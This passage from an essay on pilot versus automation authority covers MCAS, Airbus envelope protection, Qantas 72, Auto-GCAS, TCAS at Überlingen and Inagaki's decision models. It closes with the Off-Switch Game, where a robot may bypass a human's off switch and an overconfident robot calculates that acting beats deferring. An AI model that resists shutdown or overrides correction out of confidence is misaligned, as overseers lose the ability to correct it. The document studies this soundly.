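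Crews could use the cutout switches only if they recognised the problem as runaway trim, which was difficult partly because Boeing had not explained the technical details of MCAS to airlines and pilots. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* records that Boeing had also rejected the idea of an MCAS indicator light. After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add the runaway-trim procedure to their flight manuals for this kind of failure. In the second crash, the Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches, but they were flying too fast to trim by hand. Electric trim later came back on, and MCAS activated again.

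### The three-second assumption

The certification rule for autopilots assumes that a pilot begins corrective action "within a reasonable period of time". Manufacturers also have to assume how quickly a pilot will recognise and respond to failures of other flight controls. These assumptions matter because a fault can do more damage the longer it continues.

Satcom Guru's *Flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), a blog post that draws on an international review of the MAX's certification, says the pilot had three seconds to respond. On earlier Boeing aircraft, the pilot had to move only the control column in that time. On the MAX, the pilot also had to use the electric trim. Under Boeing's assumptions, the error would be limited to 0.6 units on the trim scale, small enough for the elevator to overcome. If the stabiliser moves at a steady rate, a pilot who takes nine seconds instead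 of three faces an error three times as large.

Three seconds may be reasonable if trim is the pilot's only problem, but in the accidents the faulty sensor also set off other alerts, including a stall warning. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019) examines how such combinations affect pilots and makes seven recommendations to the FAA. It says the accident crews did not respond to MCAS as its designers had assumed. It also criticises FAA guidance for allowing these assumptions without giving manufacturers clear direction about multiple alerts.

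The NTSB examined whether the assumptions about how pilots would respond were realistic. It left the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations to judge whether the pilots had acted correctly. Aerospace America reported that the NTSB wanted tests to include every alert that a failure could produce, which Boeing had not done when it first tested MCAS. Such tests would show how long pilots take to respond and how often they choose the wrong procedure. A manufacturer could then consider the slowest responses as well as the average, and redesign a system that becomes uncontrollable before many pilots have worked out what is wrong.

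### Limiting repeated activation

The FAA kept the MAX grounded until it had approved a redesign. The new software lets MCAS activate once when the measured angle of attack rises above a threshold, and not again until the angle has fallen back below it. A sensor stuck at a high reading can therefore no longer make MCAS push the nose down again each time the pilot trims it up.

The software also limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so the pilots can still control the nose with the column. An alert now warns them when the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors disagree, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) also required new crew procedures, changes to the trim wiring and a test of the sensors.

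The limit on repeated activation made the pilot's response last. The limit on stabiliser movement also gave pilots more time to respond, because they could keep control without finding the cutout switches within seconds.

### Designing an override that lasts

Pilots often try to override the automation by pushing or pulling on the controls before they have worked out what is wrong. Designers should therefore make pushing or pulling enough to override it. At Nagoya, the first officer pushed on the controls for more than 20 seconds without disconnecting the autopilots. Pulling back on the column stopped the stabiliser on earlier Boeing aircraft but not on the MAX.

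The same action should override the autopilot in every mode. A pilot under pressure shouldn't have to recall whether a push on the controls makes a small adjustment or takes over from the autopilot. This consistency is hardest to achieve near the ground, where accidentally disconnecting the autopilot can be dangerous. Designers can require more force to disconnect it there without letting it trim against the pilot.

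The override must then last after the pilot lets go. In September 1993, an Air France 747 was landing at Tahiti when its automation began a go-around. The pilot held the four thrust levers back by hand and landed, but this worked only while he held all of them. One lever slipped from his grip, and its engine went to full forward thrust. The aircraft veered off the runway and ended up in a lagoon, with only four minor injuries.

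Pilots also need to see whether the override has worked and what state the aircraft is in. They can't tell from a warning that the autopilot has disconnected that the stabiliser is at its limit. At Nagoya, the captain needed to know both. A display could show that the automation is off and how far the aircraft is out of trim, preferably before the pilot takes over.

An easy override also makes it easier for a pilot to act on a mistake. In February 1991, a controller told the crew of an Airbus A310 approaching Moscow to go around, and the crew selected go-around mode. The autopilot raised the nose as instructed, but the pilot pushed the controls forward to reduce the pitch angle. As at Nagoya, the autopilot responded by trimming the nose up. The FAA describes no fault in the autopilot.

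When the autopilot changed mode during the climb, the pilot's push disconnected it. The aircraft was now badly out of trim and pitched up to about 88 degrees. It slowed to 30 knots, stalled and fell to about 1,400 feet. It climbed, stalled and dived four times before the crew recovered, partly because they had accidentally trimmed the nose down. During this time they thought the autopilot was still engaged.

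If the autopilot had disconnected cleanly at the first firm push, this mistake would have been much less dangerous, because the pilot would have been hand-flying an aircraft that was still close to its normal trim. But a wrong override can do harm even when the autopilot disconnects cleanly. A startled pilot might disconnect an autopilot that was landing safely in fog, with too little height left to correct the error. A higher force threshold on approach makes this less likely, but a pilot who is right to override then has to push harder or find the disconnect button.

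## Limits and takeovers the machine imposes on the pilot

On most aircraft the pilot can overrule the automation, although this is sometimes difficult. Designers have made two main exceptions. Envelope protection on some airliners blocks commands that would take the aircraft past its limits, and a system on American fighters takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Both can prevent accidents that leave a pilot no time to correct a mistake. But in 2008, false sensor data made an Airbus A330 pitch down while its captain was pulling back on the stick, injuring at least 119 people.

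### How the limits act on a pilot's input

On a fly-by-wire aircraft such as the A320 or A330, the sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In "normal law", their usual mode, the computers also keep the aircraft within a set of limits. Airbus (2023) lists protections against stalling, flying too fast, pitching or banking too steeply, and overloading the structure. The main limits on a pilot's commands work like this:

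| Limit | What the pilot can command | What happens when the pilot releases the stick |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | Full back stick gives the largest angle the software permits | The angle returns to the threshold at which protection began |
| Bank | Full sideways stick gives about 67 degrees | From a steeper bank, the aircraft rolls back to 33 degrees |
| Load factor | Between 2.5 g and −1 g, or 2 g and 0 g with the slats extended | The load returns to about 1 g in level flight |

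The load factor is the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight. A level turn at bank angle φ requires a load factor of 1/cos φ. At the 67-degree bank limit, that is about 2.56 g, close to the load limit of 2.5 g, so a much steeper level turn would exceed the load limit.

Within these limits the pilot still chooses the manoeuvre. Pulling the stick fully back gives the most lift the software allows, which is what a pilot wants when climbing to avoid high ground.

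### When the protection disappears

The computers can enforce a limit only if they can measure how close the aircraft is to it. Airbus says the protections remain after any single system failure but may be lost after certain combinations of failures. The computers then switch from normal law to alternate law, which keeps some protections, or to direct law, which keeps none. In direct law, the control surfaces move in proportion to the stick, much as on an older aircraft.

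The failures that remove protection often give the crew other problems to solve at the same time. In June 2009, an Air France A330 was crossing the Atlantic when ice probably blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected and the computers switched to alternate law, in which stall protection no longer worked. The crew then stalled the aircraft and did not recognise the stall, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing everyone aboard.

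Pilots therefore need to know which law is active before they rely on the stick. Airbus (2023) calls protection against high angles of attack a "safety net" and tells crews to pull the stick fully back when they need the aircraft's best performance. It also tells them to begin stall recovery immediately if they get a stall warning, since the aircraft may have reverted to an unprotected law. Stall recovery starts with lowering the nose, so the correct stick input is nearly the opposite once the protection is lost.

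### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus uses hard limits, which a pilot cannot exceed in normal law. Boeing chose soft limits for the 777, its first fly-by-wire airliner. When the pilot banks past about 35 degrees, for example, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can bank further by continuing to turn it. The pilot can also disconnect the primary flight computers with a switch.

In Tessier and Dehais's terms, a hard limit prevents the pilot from pre-empting the machine, while a soft limit lets the pilot do so but makes it physically harder.

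Airbus argues that hard limits free pilots to act quickly. Few airline pilots have flown a 2.5 g manoeuvre, so a pilot avoiding a mountain or another aircraft might pull too gently for fear of stalling or breaking the wings. With hard limits, the pilot can pull the stick all the way back and let the computers hold the aircraft at the limit.

Boeing argues that the pilot should have the last word because designers cannot foresee every emergency. With a soft limit, growing force on the controls warns the pilot but still lets them continue, as they may have a good reason to do so. A soft limit also does less harm when the computer is wrong about where the limit is, because the pilot can push through it. But Boeing did not follow this principle on the 737 MAX, where MCAS moved the stabiliser against the pilots' inputs.

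Supporters of soft limits often cite the China Airlines 747 that lost control off San Francisco in 1985. Its crew recovered from a near-vertical dive by pulling an estimated 5.5 g, more than twice the design limit. The pull-out damaged the tail but saved the aircraft. Airbus replied that an A320 would never have entered the dive, because its protections would have kept it level after the engine failed.

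A harder pull-out loses less height. At a given speed, its radius is roughly proportional to 1/(n − 1), where n is the load factor, so holding 2.5 g instead of 5.5 g would take about three times the height. But the 747's crew probably reached 5.5 g only briefly, and they regained control with about 10,000 feet remaining, so a gentler recovery may also have been possible. The case supports letting pilots exceed the design load in an extreme emergency, but it does not prove that this crew had to.

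### Qantas Flight 72

Hard limits are most dangerous when the computer receives false information. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 flying from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew had an accident while cruising at 37,000 feet. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces the accident to one faulty data unit and a gap in the software that checked its readings.

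The A330 has three units that supply air data, including the angle of attack. The flight control computers used their readings as follows:

1. They compared the three angles 25 times a second and normally flew by the average of the first two.
2. If either of those differed too much from the median of all three, the computers ignored both and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If a reading stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
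4. After the 1.2 seconds, they took the current average of the two units for one sample without comparing it with the third.

This method handled a single spike, a steady drift or a sudden permanent change. But two short spikes could get through if the second was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ended, because the computers stopped checking for errors at that moment and neither spike lasted long enough for them to reject the unit.

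On the Qantas flight, unit 1 gave a false angle of attack of 50.6 degrees while unit 2 gave about 2.3 degrees. Their average was about 26 degrees, so the computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall and moved the elevators 10 degrees to push the nose down. High angle-of-attack protection supplied 4 degrees, and the other 6 came from a separate function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed.

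The captain had been flying by hand for most of the two minutes since the autopilot disconnected, and he immediately pulled back on his stick. For about 1.8 seconds, it had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. Less than three minutes later, the aircraft pitched down again, less sharply, and the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. The computers then changed to alternate law, which removed the angle-of-attack protection for the rest of the flight. The crew diverted to Learmonth, an airfield in Western Australia, and landed safely. Twelve people were seriously injured.

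Near Pamplona in 2014, the A321's crew had time to find the switches that stopped the protection. The Qantas captain had no such chance because both interventions ended before he could have diagnosed the problem. Their short duration limited the first descent to 690 feet, but it did not protect the people in the cabin, where at least 60 passengers were sitting without their seat belts fastened.

Using the median of the three readings would have kept out these spikes, because two of the readings were normal. Airbus had avoided the median because sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the fuselage, while sensor 1 is on the left. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, the two on the right can be wrong together, and the median would then be one of the wrong readings. Airbus's averaging method dealt with this problem but could let through spikes like these, which are a much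 rarer problem.

According to the ATSB, this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. The bureau considered a worse outcome very unlikely. Close to the ground, where a sudden dive would be most dangerous, the protection waited two seconds before acting, long enough for the computers to reject a faulty unit. Airbus later redesigned the software to prevent the same accident. The low rate is reassuring about this fault, but Airbus's reviews and simulations had not found it in advance.

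### What protection did on the Hudson

Three months later, on 15 January 2009, a US Airways A320 struck geese after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost nearly all thrust from both engines. The captain landed it on the Hudson River, and everyone survived. The NTSB (2025) found that envelope protection had both helped and hindered him.

The stall protection on US Airways Flight 1549 was still working partly because the captain had started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that can supply electricity when the main engines fail. FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings* (2025) lists the NTSB's conclusion that this improved the outcome, because the aircraft stayed in normal law, the flight-control mode that includes stall protection.

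The captain then had trouble maintaining his intended speed. Ground-proximity alerts took priority over the spoken low-speed warning, so it did not sound. The aircraft slowed enough to enter alpha protection, and when he pulled the stick fully back in the last 50 feet to soften the landing, the software weakened his command. According to a passage from the NTSB report reproduced in the forum discussion *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, the angle of attack at touchdown was 13 to 14 degrees, below the maximum of 17.5 for the aircraft's weight and configuration.

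The A320 hit the water at 12.5 feet per second, more than three times the rate assumed in its ditching certification, and the impact broke open the rear fuselage. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* says that the protection "inhibited the flare". The NTSB put more weight on the low airspeed, which led to the high angle of attack and made the flare difficult. It also noted that the pilot could pull the stick fully back without risking a stall.

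A soft limit might have let the captain use some of the remaining 3.5 degrees. It might also have let him pull too far and stall just above the river, since he was busy with other warnings and could not watch the speed scale continuously. Even without that pressure, few pilots could have met the ditching targets. In simulator tests, pilots who knew both engines would fail met the touchdown targets in only one of 12 attempts.

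The crew had never learned that the software could weaken a pull on the stick before the aircraft reached its maximum angle. The NTSB recommended that operators of Airbus aircraft teach their pilots this. Pilots who know it have another reason to keep their speed up, because they cannot count on the stick alone to slow the descent near the water.

### Whether either philosophy is safer

Airbus says in-flight loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89 percent on the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* gives a similar figure, a 90 percent reduction between the third and fourth generations of aircraft. But neither figure separates hard limits from soft ones, and Airbus counts Boeing's 777 and 787 among the aircraft with envelope protection.

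The comparison between generations is good evidence that the newer aircraft are safer, and protection probably contributed. But displays, engine reliability and training also improved between generations, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from protection, or whether letting pilots exceed the limits makes any difference.

A direct comparison would need a very large number of flights because these accidents are now so rare. Suppose one design has a fatal loss of control once in 50 million flights on average, and another has twice that rate. After 25 million flights each, the safer design would have a 61 percent chance of having had no such accident, and the more dangerous one a 37 percent chance. If neither had had one, that would be little evidence of which was safer. The aircraft also fly different routes with different crews, so a difference in their records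 might have another cause.

The available data therefore do not show that either philosophy is safer. Individual cases support both. A soft limit would have been better for a captain fighting an aircraft that was responding to false data, while a hard limit can protect a pilot who panics and pulls back too hard on the controls.

### Pulling up at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is designed to prevent crashes in which a fighter pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. This can happen when the pilot becomes disoriented, concentrates too long on a target, or loses consciousness in a hard turn as blood drains from the head. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites an Air Force estimate that such crashes cause 26 percent of F-16 losses but 75 percent of F-16 fatalities. Pilots who don't know they are about to hit the ground have no reason to eject,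 which helps explain the higher share of fatalities.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes nearly three decades of research with the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA. Flight tests for the F-16 began in 2009, and the Air Force started fitting the system to its aircraft in 2014. It works in five steps:

1. Prediction: the computer repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began now.
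2. Terrain comparison: it compares that path with a stored map of ground heights, adding a margin for errors in the map and the aircraft's position.
3. Activation: when the recovery path is about to touch the ground plus the margin, the system takes control.
4. Recovery: it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g.
5. Return: once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the pilot has control again.

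The system checks whether a recovery would still work, rather than whether the aircraft is heading towards the ground. Fighters often dive at the ground on purpose, so an alarm based only on the aircraft's current path would go off during ordinary attacks.

A simplified example shows how late the system can wait. Take an F-16 diving at 30 degrees at about 485 knots, or 820 feet per second. It loses 410 feet of height each second. If rolling upright takes one second and the pull-up is at 5 g, the height needed is approximately:

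410 + (820² / (32.2 × 4)) × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 410 + 700 = 1,110 feet

A pilot who starts to pull out of a dive at 2,000 feet never triggers the system. If the system acted five seconds earlier, it would take over at about 3,160 feet and interrupt the same pilot during a normal dive. Acting late avoids most conflicts between pilot and system, because a conscious pilot who had seen the ground would already have pulled up by then.

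Waiting also leaves little room for error. In this dive, a 200-foot error in the ground's height uses up about half a second. Designers have to add enough margin to cover such errors without making the system interfere with low flying.

### Do no harm comes first

The developers ranked the system's requirements in this order:

- Do no harm.
- Do not impede the pilot.
- Avoid collisions.

Preventing collisions is the system's whole purpose, but it ranks last among the requirements. Engineers use this order to decide what to do when the aims conflict. If the computer has lost track of the aircraft's position, an automatic pull-up could be dangerous, for example beneath another aircraft, so the system should not intervene, even though it might fail to prevent a real collision. The second requirement rules out a larger margin that would save a few more aircraft but interrupt many normal attacks.

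The second requirement also helps meet the third. Pilots who expect a system to interrupt them will turn it off, and then it cannot save anyone. They are more likely to leave it on if it acts rarely and only when they would agree with it.

According to Defence Blog, Auto-GCAS works in the background without any action from the pilot, but the pilot can still override it. The pilot must be conscious to do so, for example after seeing that the map is wrong. Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* describes a version that first prompts the pilot, then takes over temporarily if the pilot does not respond. This resembles a veto window, except that a pilot who pulls up in time removes the need for a takeover.

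### Saves and trust

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, the highest official count published. An earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. The pilots outnumber the aircraft because some F-16s have two seats.

One of the saves involved a trainee from an allied country. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that he lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre, and the system rolled his F-16 upright as it headed for the ground. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* attributes the blackout to g-forces. With the pilot unconscious, the aircraft would almost certainly have crashed. It is harder to be sure when the pilot was awake and might have pulled up a moment later, so the number of saves depends partly on the Air Force's judgement.

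AFRL also says the system can prevent 98 percent of the F-16 crashes in which a controllable aircraft hits the ground. Unlike the count of saves, this figure describes what the design should achieve rather than what has happened in service. Neither figure includes unwanted activations, which we would need to know to judge how well the system meets its first two requirements.

For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots about their trust in the system during its early service. The pilots generally trusted it, and more so after hearing that it had saved lives, but they kept some healthy scepticism. They did not think an activation would damage a pilot's reputation. The study also found that a display cue of an imminent activation might change how pilots flew. They could start using the cue to judge how low they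 could safely fly, which would use up the margin the system was meant to protect.

*Comparing Trust in Auto-GCAS Between Experienced and Novice Air Force Pilots* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found that the two groups trusted the system about equally, but novices showed more potential for complacency. These findings rest on self-reported attitudes, so they don't establish that novices fly less carefully with the system on. They do suggest that training should keep treating an activation as a narrow escape.

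### The Überlingen collision

Airborne collision advisories raise a related problem, because the machine's instruction can conflict with a controller's. The TCAS units on the two aircraft exchange signals to coordinate their resolution advisories. One crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend, so each pilot relies on the other to obey.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was handling two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of his conflict warning system. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision.

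Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew discussed the contradiction, but the controller repeated his instruction and they kept descending. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

The possible combinations show why neither crew could solve the problem alone:

| Tupolev follows | Boeing follows | Result |
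|---|---|---|
| TCAS | TCAS | The Tupolev climbs and the Boeing descends |
| Controller | Controller | The Tupolev descends and the Boeing stays level |
| TCAS | Controller | The Tupolev climbs and the Boeing stays level |
| Controller | TCAS | Both descend |

Either source of instructions could have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the other crew followed TCAS. BFU, which investigated the collision, found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the more important protection and TCAS as an additional aid, so its crew had some reason to follow the controller.

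Eighteen months earlier, in January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend and the other followed a TCAS advisory to descend. One aircraft manoeuvred sharply to avoid the other, injuring about 100 people.

### Whom the pilot must obey

Since ICAO changed its procedures in 2003, pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if a controller instructs otherwise, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Once a crew reports that it is responding, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

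The rule gives TCAS priority over the controller because TCAS has more up-to-date information about the two aircraft and can coordinate their movements directly. A controller may be working from a radar picture several seconds old and has to speak to the crews one at a time. But the controller knows about other traffic and can separate aircraft much earlier, so this priority makes sense only in the last half-minute or so before a possible collision.

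Ordinary TCAS cannot move the controls, so its authority comes from a rule requiring pilots to follow its advisories. The pilot in command still has the right to refuse an unsafe advisory, but that exception has to stay narrow because the other aircraft's crew are relying on the pilot to follow it.

Airbus has since connected TCAS to the autopilot, an arrangement regulators first certified on the A380 in 2009. On aircraft without this connection, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and follows coloured bands on the vertical speed display. The connection lets an engaged autopilot fly the advisory and level off when the conflict is over, while the pilot monitors the manoeuvre and can disconnect the autopilot at any time. If the autopilot is already off, the pilot flies the manoeuvre by hand, using guidance from the display.

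Automatic flying saves the time a pilot takes to react. At 1,500 feet per minute, an aircraft gains 25 feet of vertical separation each second, so a five-second delay reduces that separation by 125 feet. Automatic flying can also prevent a startled pilot from climbing or descending too far and creating a conflict with a third aircraft.

Connecting TCAS to the autopilot also means that the aircraft avoids the other aircraft unless the pilot intervenes, whereas previously it continued into the conflict if the pilot did nothing.

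### The conditions these exceptions share

Designers and regulators have accepted these exceptions where there are only seconds to act, the machine has one narrow task, false activations are rare, and the takeover is usually brief.

| | Hard angle-of-attack limit | Auto-GCAS | Autopilot flying a TCAS advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Seconds or less | A second or two | About half a minute at most |
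| Task | Prevent a stall | Miss the ground | Miss another aircraft |
| Main source of false activation | Wrong angle-of-attack data | Wrong position or terrain data | Wrong data about the other aircraft |
| End of the takeover | The measured angle falls | The aircraft clears the ground | The conflict is over |
| Pilot's way out | None through the stick in normal law | Override function | Disconnect the autopilot |

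Short deadlines make the pilot's approval impractical but don't guarantee that the machine is right, so its reliability has to come from testing before the flight. This testing is easier for a narrow task. Engineers can simulate thousands of dives towards known terrain, but they cannot test every reason a crew might have for diverting to another airport. Even for a narrow task, thorough testing can miss a rare combination of inputs, as happened with Qantas 72.

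A brief takeover limits the harm a false activation can do, provided that it ends. False readings kept the A321's protection active and made MCAS start again. The time limit therefore must not depend on the data that triggered the takeover, or the pilot needs a quick way to end the takeover.

Hard envelope protection meets this last condition least well, because pulling back, the pilot's instinctive response, cannot end a false activation. Auto-GCAS and the TCAS autopilot let the pilot override them directly and still handle emergencies that allow only seconds to respond. Autoland takes over for much longer and performs many tasks, so its justification depends on the pilot being unable to fly. In general, the case for giving a machine such authority depends on how likely and how harmful the pilot's and the machine's mistakes are, which can be compared using formal models.

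## Models of when the machine should wait for the pilot

Whether a machine should wait for the pilot depends on how often each of them is wrong and how much harm the delay would cause. Formal models quantify these factors, and their results support the pilot's final authority in many situations but not all. On a runway, the right choice can change within seconds.

### A small model of asking first

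Take a machine that proposes one action, such as a turn away from traffic. It can act at once or wait for the pilot to approve or reject the turn. Five quantities describe the choice:

- *p* is the probability that the proposal is right.
- *B* is the gain from carrying out a right proposal.
- *C* is the cost of carrying out a wrong one.
- *e* is the probability that the pilot misjudges the proposal, by rejecting a right one or approving a wrong one.
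- *k* is the fraction of the gain that remains after the wait.

If doing nothing is worth 0, the average values are:

Acting at once = *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

Waiting = *p*(1 − *e*)*kB* − (1 − *p*)*eC*

When the machine waits, it gets the reduced gain *kB* only if the pilot approves a correct proposal, and loses *C* only if the pilot approves a wrong one. The table uses illustrative numbers, with *e* = 0.05 and *B* = *C* = 1.

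| *p* | *k* | Acting at once | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 | Wait |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.68 | Act |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.52 | Wait |

If delay doesn't reduce the gain, this machine should wait whenever *p* is below 0.95, the pilot's chance of judging correctly. If delay reduces the gain by a fifth, the limit falls to about 0.80. Raising *C* to 10 then lifts the limit to about 0.975, so a machine that is usually right should still wait if its rare mistakes are very harmful.

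Using one error rate for both kinds of mistake overstates how well pilots catch faulty actions, since the airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's simulator often approved them. If a pilot rejects 5 percent of right proposals but approves half of the wrong ones, then with *p* = 0.9 and no penalty for delay, waiting is worth 0.805, hardly more than acting at once. If the pilot approves everything, waiting only adds delay.

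### Engine failure near decision speed

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba, applied this kind of reasoning to an engine failure during take-off. Under the standard rule, the pilot should stop if the aircraft is below V1, the take-off decision speed, and at or above V1 should take off and then make an emergency landing.

The rule for rejecting a take-off is simple, but Inagaki (2003) points out in *Adaptive Automation* that the pilot has only one or two seconds to apply it. In that time the pilot must recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to stop, and pull back the throttles. Pilots sometimes get this wrong, and Inagaki notes that unnecessary rejected take-offs end in runway overruns every year.

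His model makes three assumptions:

- The sensor that detects engine failures can give a false alert.
- The pilot can misread the situation or hesitate, partly because a burst tyre or a bird strike may produce similar symptoms.
- A wrong or late decision has a cost that depends on the circumstances.

Inagaki then calculated the expected loss once an alert has sounded. He concluded that neither the pilot nor the computer should always make the decision. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1. The computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate because it is unclear whether the engine has failed. Between these speeds, the better choice depends on the situation.

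In the small model, *k* is close to 1 early in the take-off run and falls sharply near V1. At 140 knots, an aircraft covers about 470 feet of runway during two seconds of hesitation, so a decision to stop that was right when the alert sounded may be wrong by the time the pilot acts on it.

Inagaki also considered what would have to change for the pilot to keep authority throughout. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. He proposed displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. In experiments he ran with Takae and Moray, however, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority moved between person and computer.

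The result depends on the computer judging well in exactly the cases that confuse the pilot. An engine failure is only one of several reasons to stop, and a computer that relies on the same faulty sensor would repeat the sensor's error with more authority. Aircraft designers already use a milder measure. Inagaki describes a fire bell that stays silent after V1 until the aircraft reaches about 400 feet or about 25 seconds have passed. This removes a prompt to stop but leaves the decision with the pilot.

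### When the machine may act unasked

Inagaki and Sheridan argue more generally, on probabilistic grounds, that a machine should sometimes take authority without being asked. An illustrative calculation shows how such an argument can work. Suppose 90 percent of a machine's warnings are genuine. An alert pilot fails to respond to 10 percent of the genuine ones and rightly ignores 80 percent of the false ones. If the pilot does not respond, the probability that the warning is genuine is:

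(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

The alert pilot's inaction is therefore strong evidence that the machine is wrong. If the pilot is overloaded and misses half of the genuine warnings, the probability rises to about 0.85. The machine should act when this probability exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*), where *B* is now the gain from a needed intervention and *C* is the cost of a needless one. In the earlier storm example, *B* is 20 and *C* is 1, so the threshold is only about 0.05 and the machine should act whether the pilot is alert or overloaded.

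A pilot's actions can also show what the pilot wants. Before the 1995 crash near Cali, the crew responded to a terrain warning by applying maximum thrust but left the speed brakes extended. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash. A pilot is unlikely to want maximum thrust and speed brakes together, so retracting the brakes automatically would have helped the crew do what they were already trying to do.

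Inagaki himself raises the objection that computers fail too. If pilots have to watch a computer in case it takes over wrongly, they gain another task. Professor Amy Pritchett objects more broadly in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*. She criticises the aviation industry for treating autonomy as an independent actor that "grabs the controls" while people watch passively, and calls for teams with shared responsibility and explainable behaviour.

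Laboratory experiments that Inagaki reviews give some support both to waiting for the person and to letting automation start by itself. In one, people managed resources more efficiently when they decided for themselves when to turn on automation. In another, automation that started by itself worked better when the workload changed abruptly. In a third, tired participants were less likely to turn on automation that would have helped them. Inagaki and Moray (1999) add that people may not accept a machine that takes authority. They found that people's trust in the machine depended on how reliable it was.

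The best arrangement also depends on what designers want to improve. Inagaki and two colleagues simulated an emergency procedure at a nuclear power plant. A veto window minimised the expected time to finish the task, while management by exception gave the lowest mental workload.

### Why a machine can gain from being stopped

So far the machine's uncertainty has been about facts, such as whether an engine has failed. It may also be unsure what the human wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper on AI safety, models this case. In the model, a robot tries to maximise value for a human but does not know exactly what the human values. The human can switch the robot off, unless the robot first acts in a way that bypasses the switch.

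Let *U* be the value to the human of the action the robot is considering. The human knows *U*, while the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The payoffs are the same for both:

| Robot's choice | If the human wants to stop it | If the human lets it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

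Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Here E is the average over the robot's probability distribution, and π(*U*) is the probability that the human lets the action proceed. A perfectly rational human allows every action with a positive *U* and stops those with a negative *U*. Waiting then keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0, so Δ cannot be negative. It is positive whenever the robot's distribution includes both good and bad outcomes.

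Suppose the robot gives the action a 90 percent chance of being worth 1 and a 10 percent chance of being worth −1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.80 and waiting has an expected value of 0.90, so Δ is 0.10. This example is the small model with *e* = 0 and *k* = 1.

The robot gains from waiting because the human's decision carries information about *U*. A shutdown caused by a random event such as lightning would carry no such information, so waiting would never beat the better of the other two choices.

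### When the human errs or the machine is too sure

The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler cannot judge its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

To model less extreme cases, they assume that people make more mistakes when less is at stake:

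π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β))

The parameter β measures how unreliable the human is. Near 0, the human is almost always right, and as β grows, the choices become random. If the robot's distribution for *U* is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive to wait is:

Δ = σ²E[π′(*U*)] − |μ|Pr(correction)

π′(*U*) is the rate at which the human's approval becomes more likely as *U* increases, and Pr(correction) is the probability that the human reverses the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's choices track *U* well. The second is the expected loss if the human made the same number of corrections at random.

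A robot that is certain about *U* has σ = 0, so it gains nothing by waiting, and any chance of human error makes acting on its own estimate better by its calculation. Overconfidence has a similar effect. In the small model with *e* = 0.05 and no cost of delay, if the machine estimates *p* as 0.99 when it is 0.90, it calculates a value of 0.98 for acting and 0.94 for waiting, so it acts. The true values are 0.80 and 0.85, so it should have waited.

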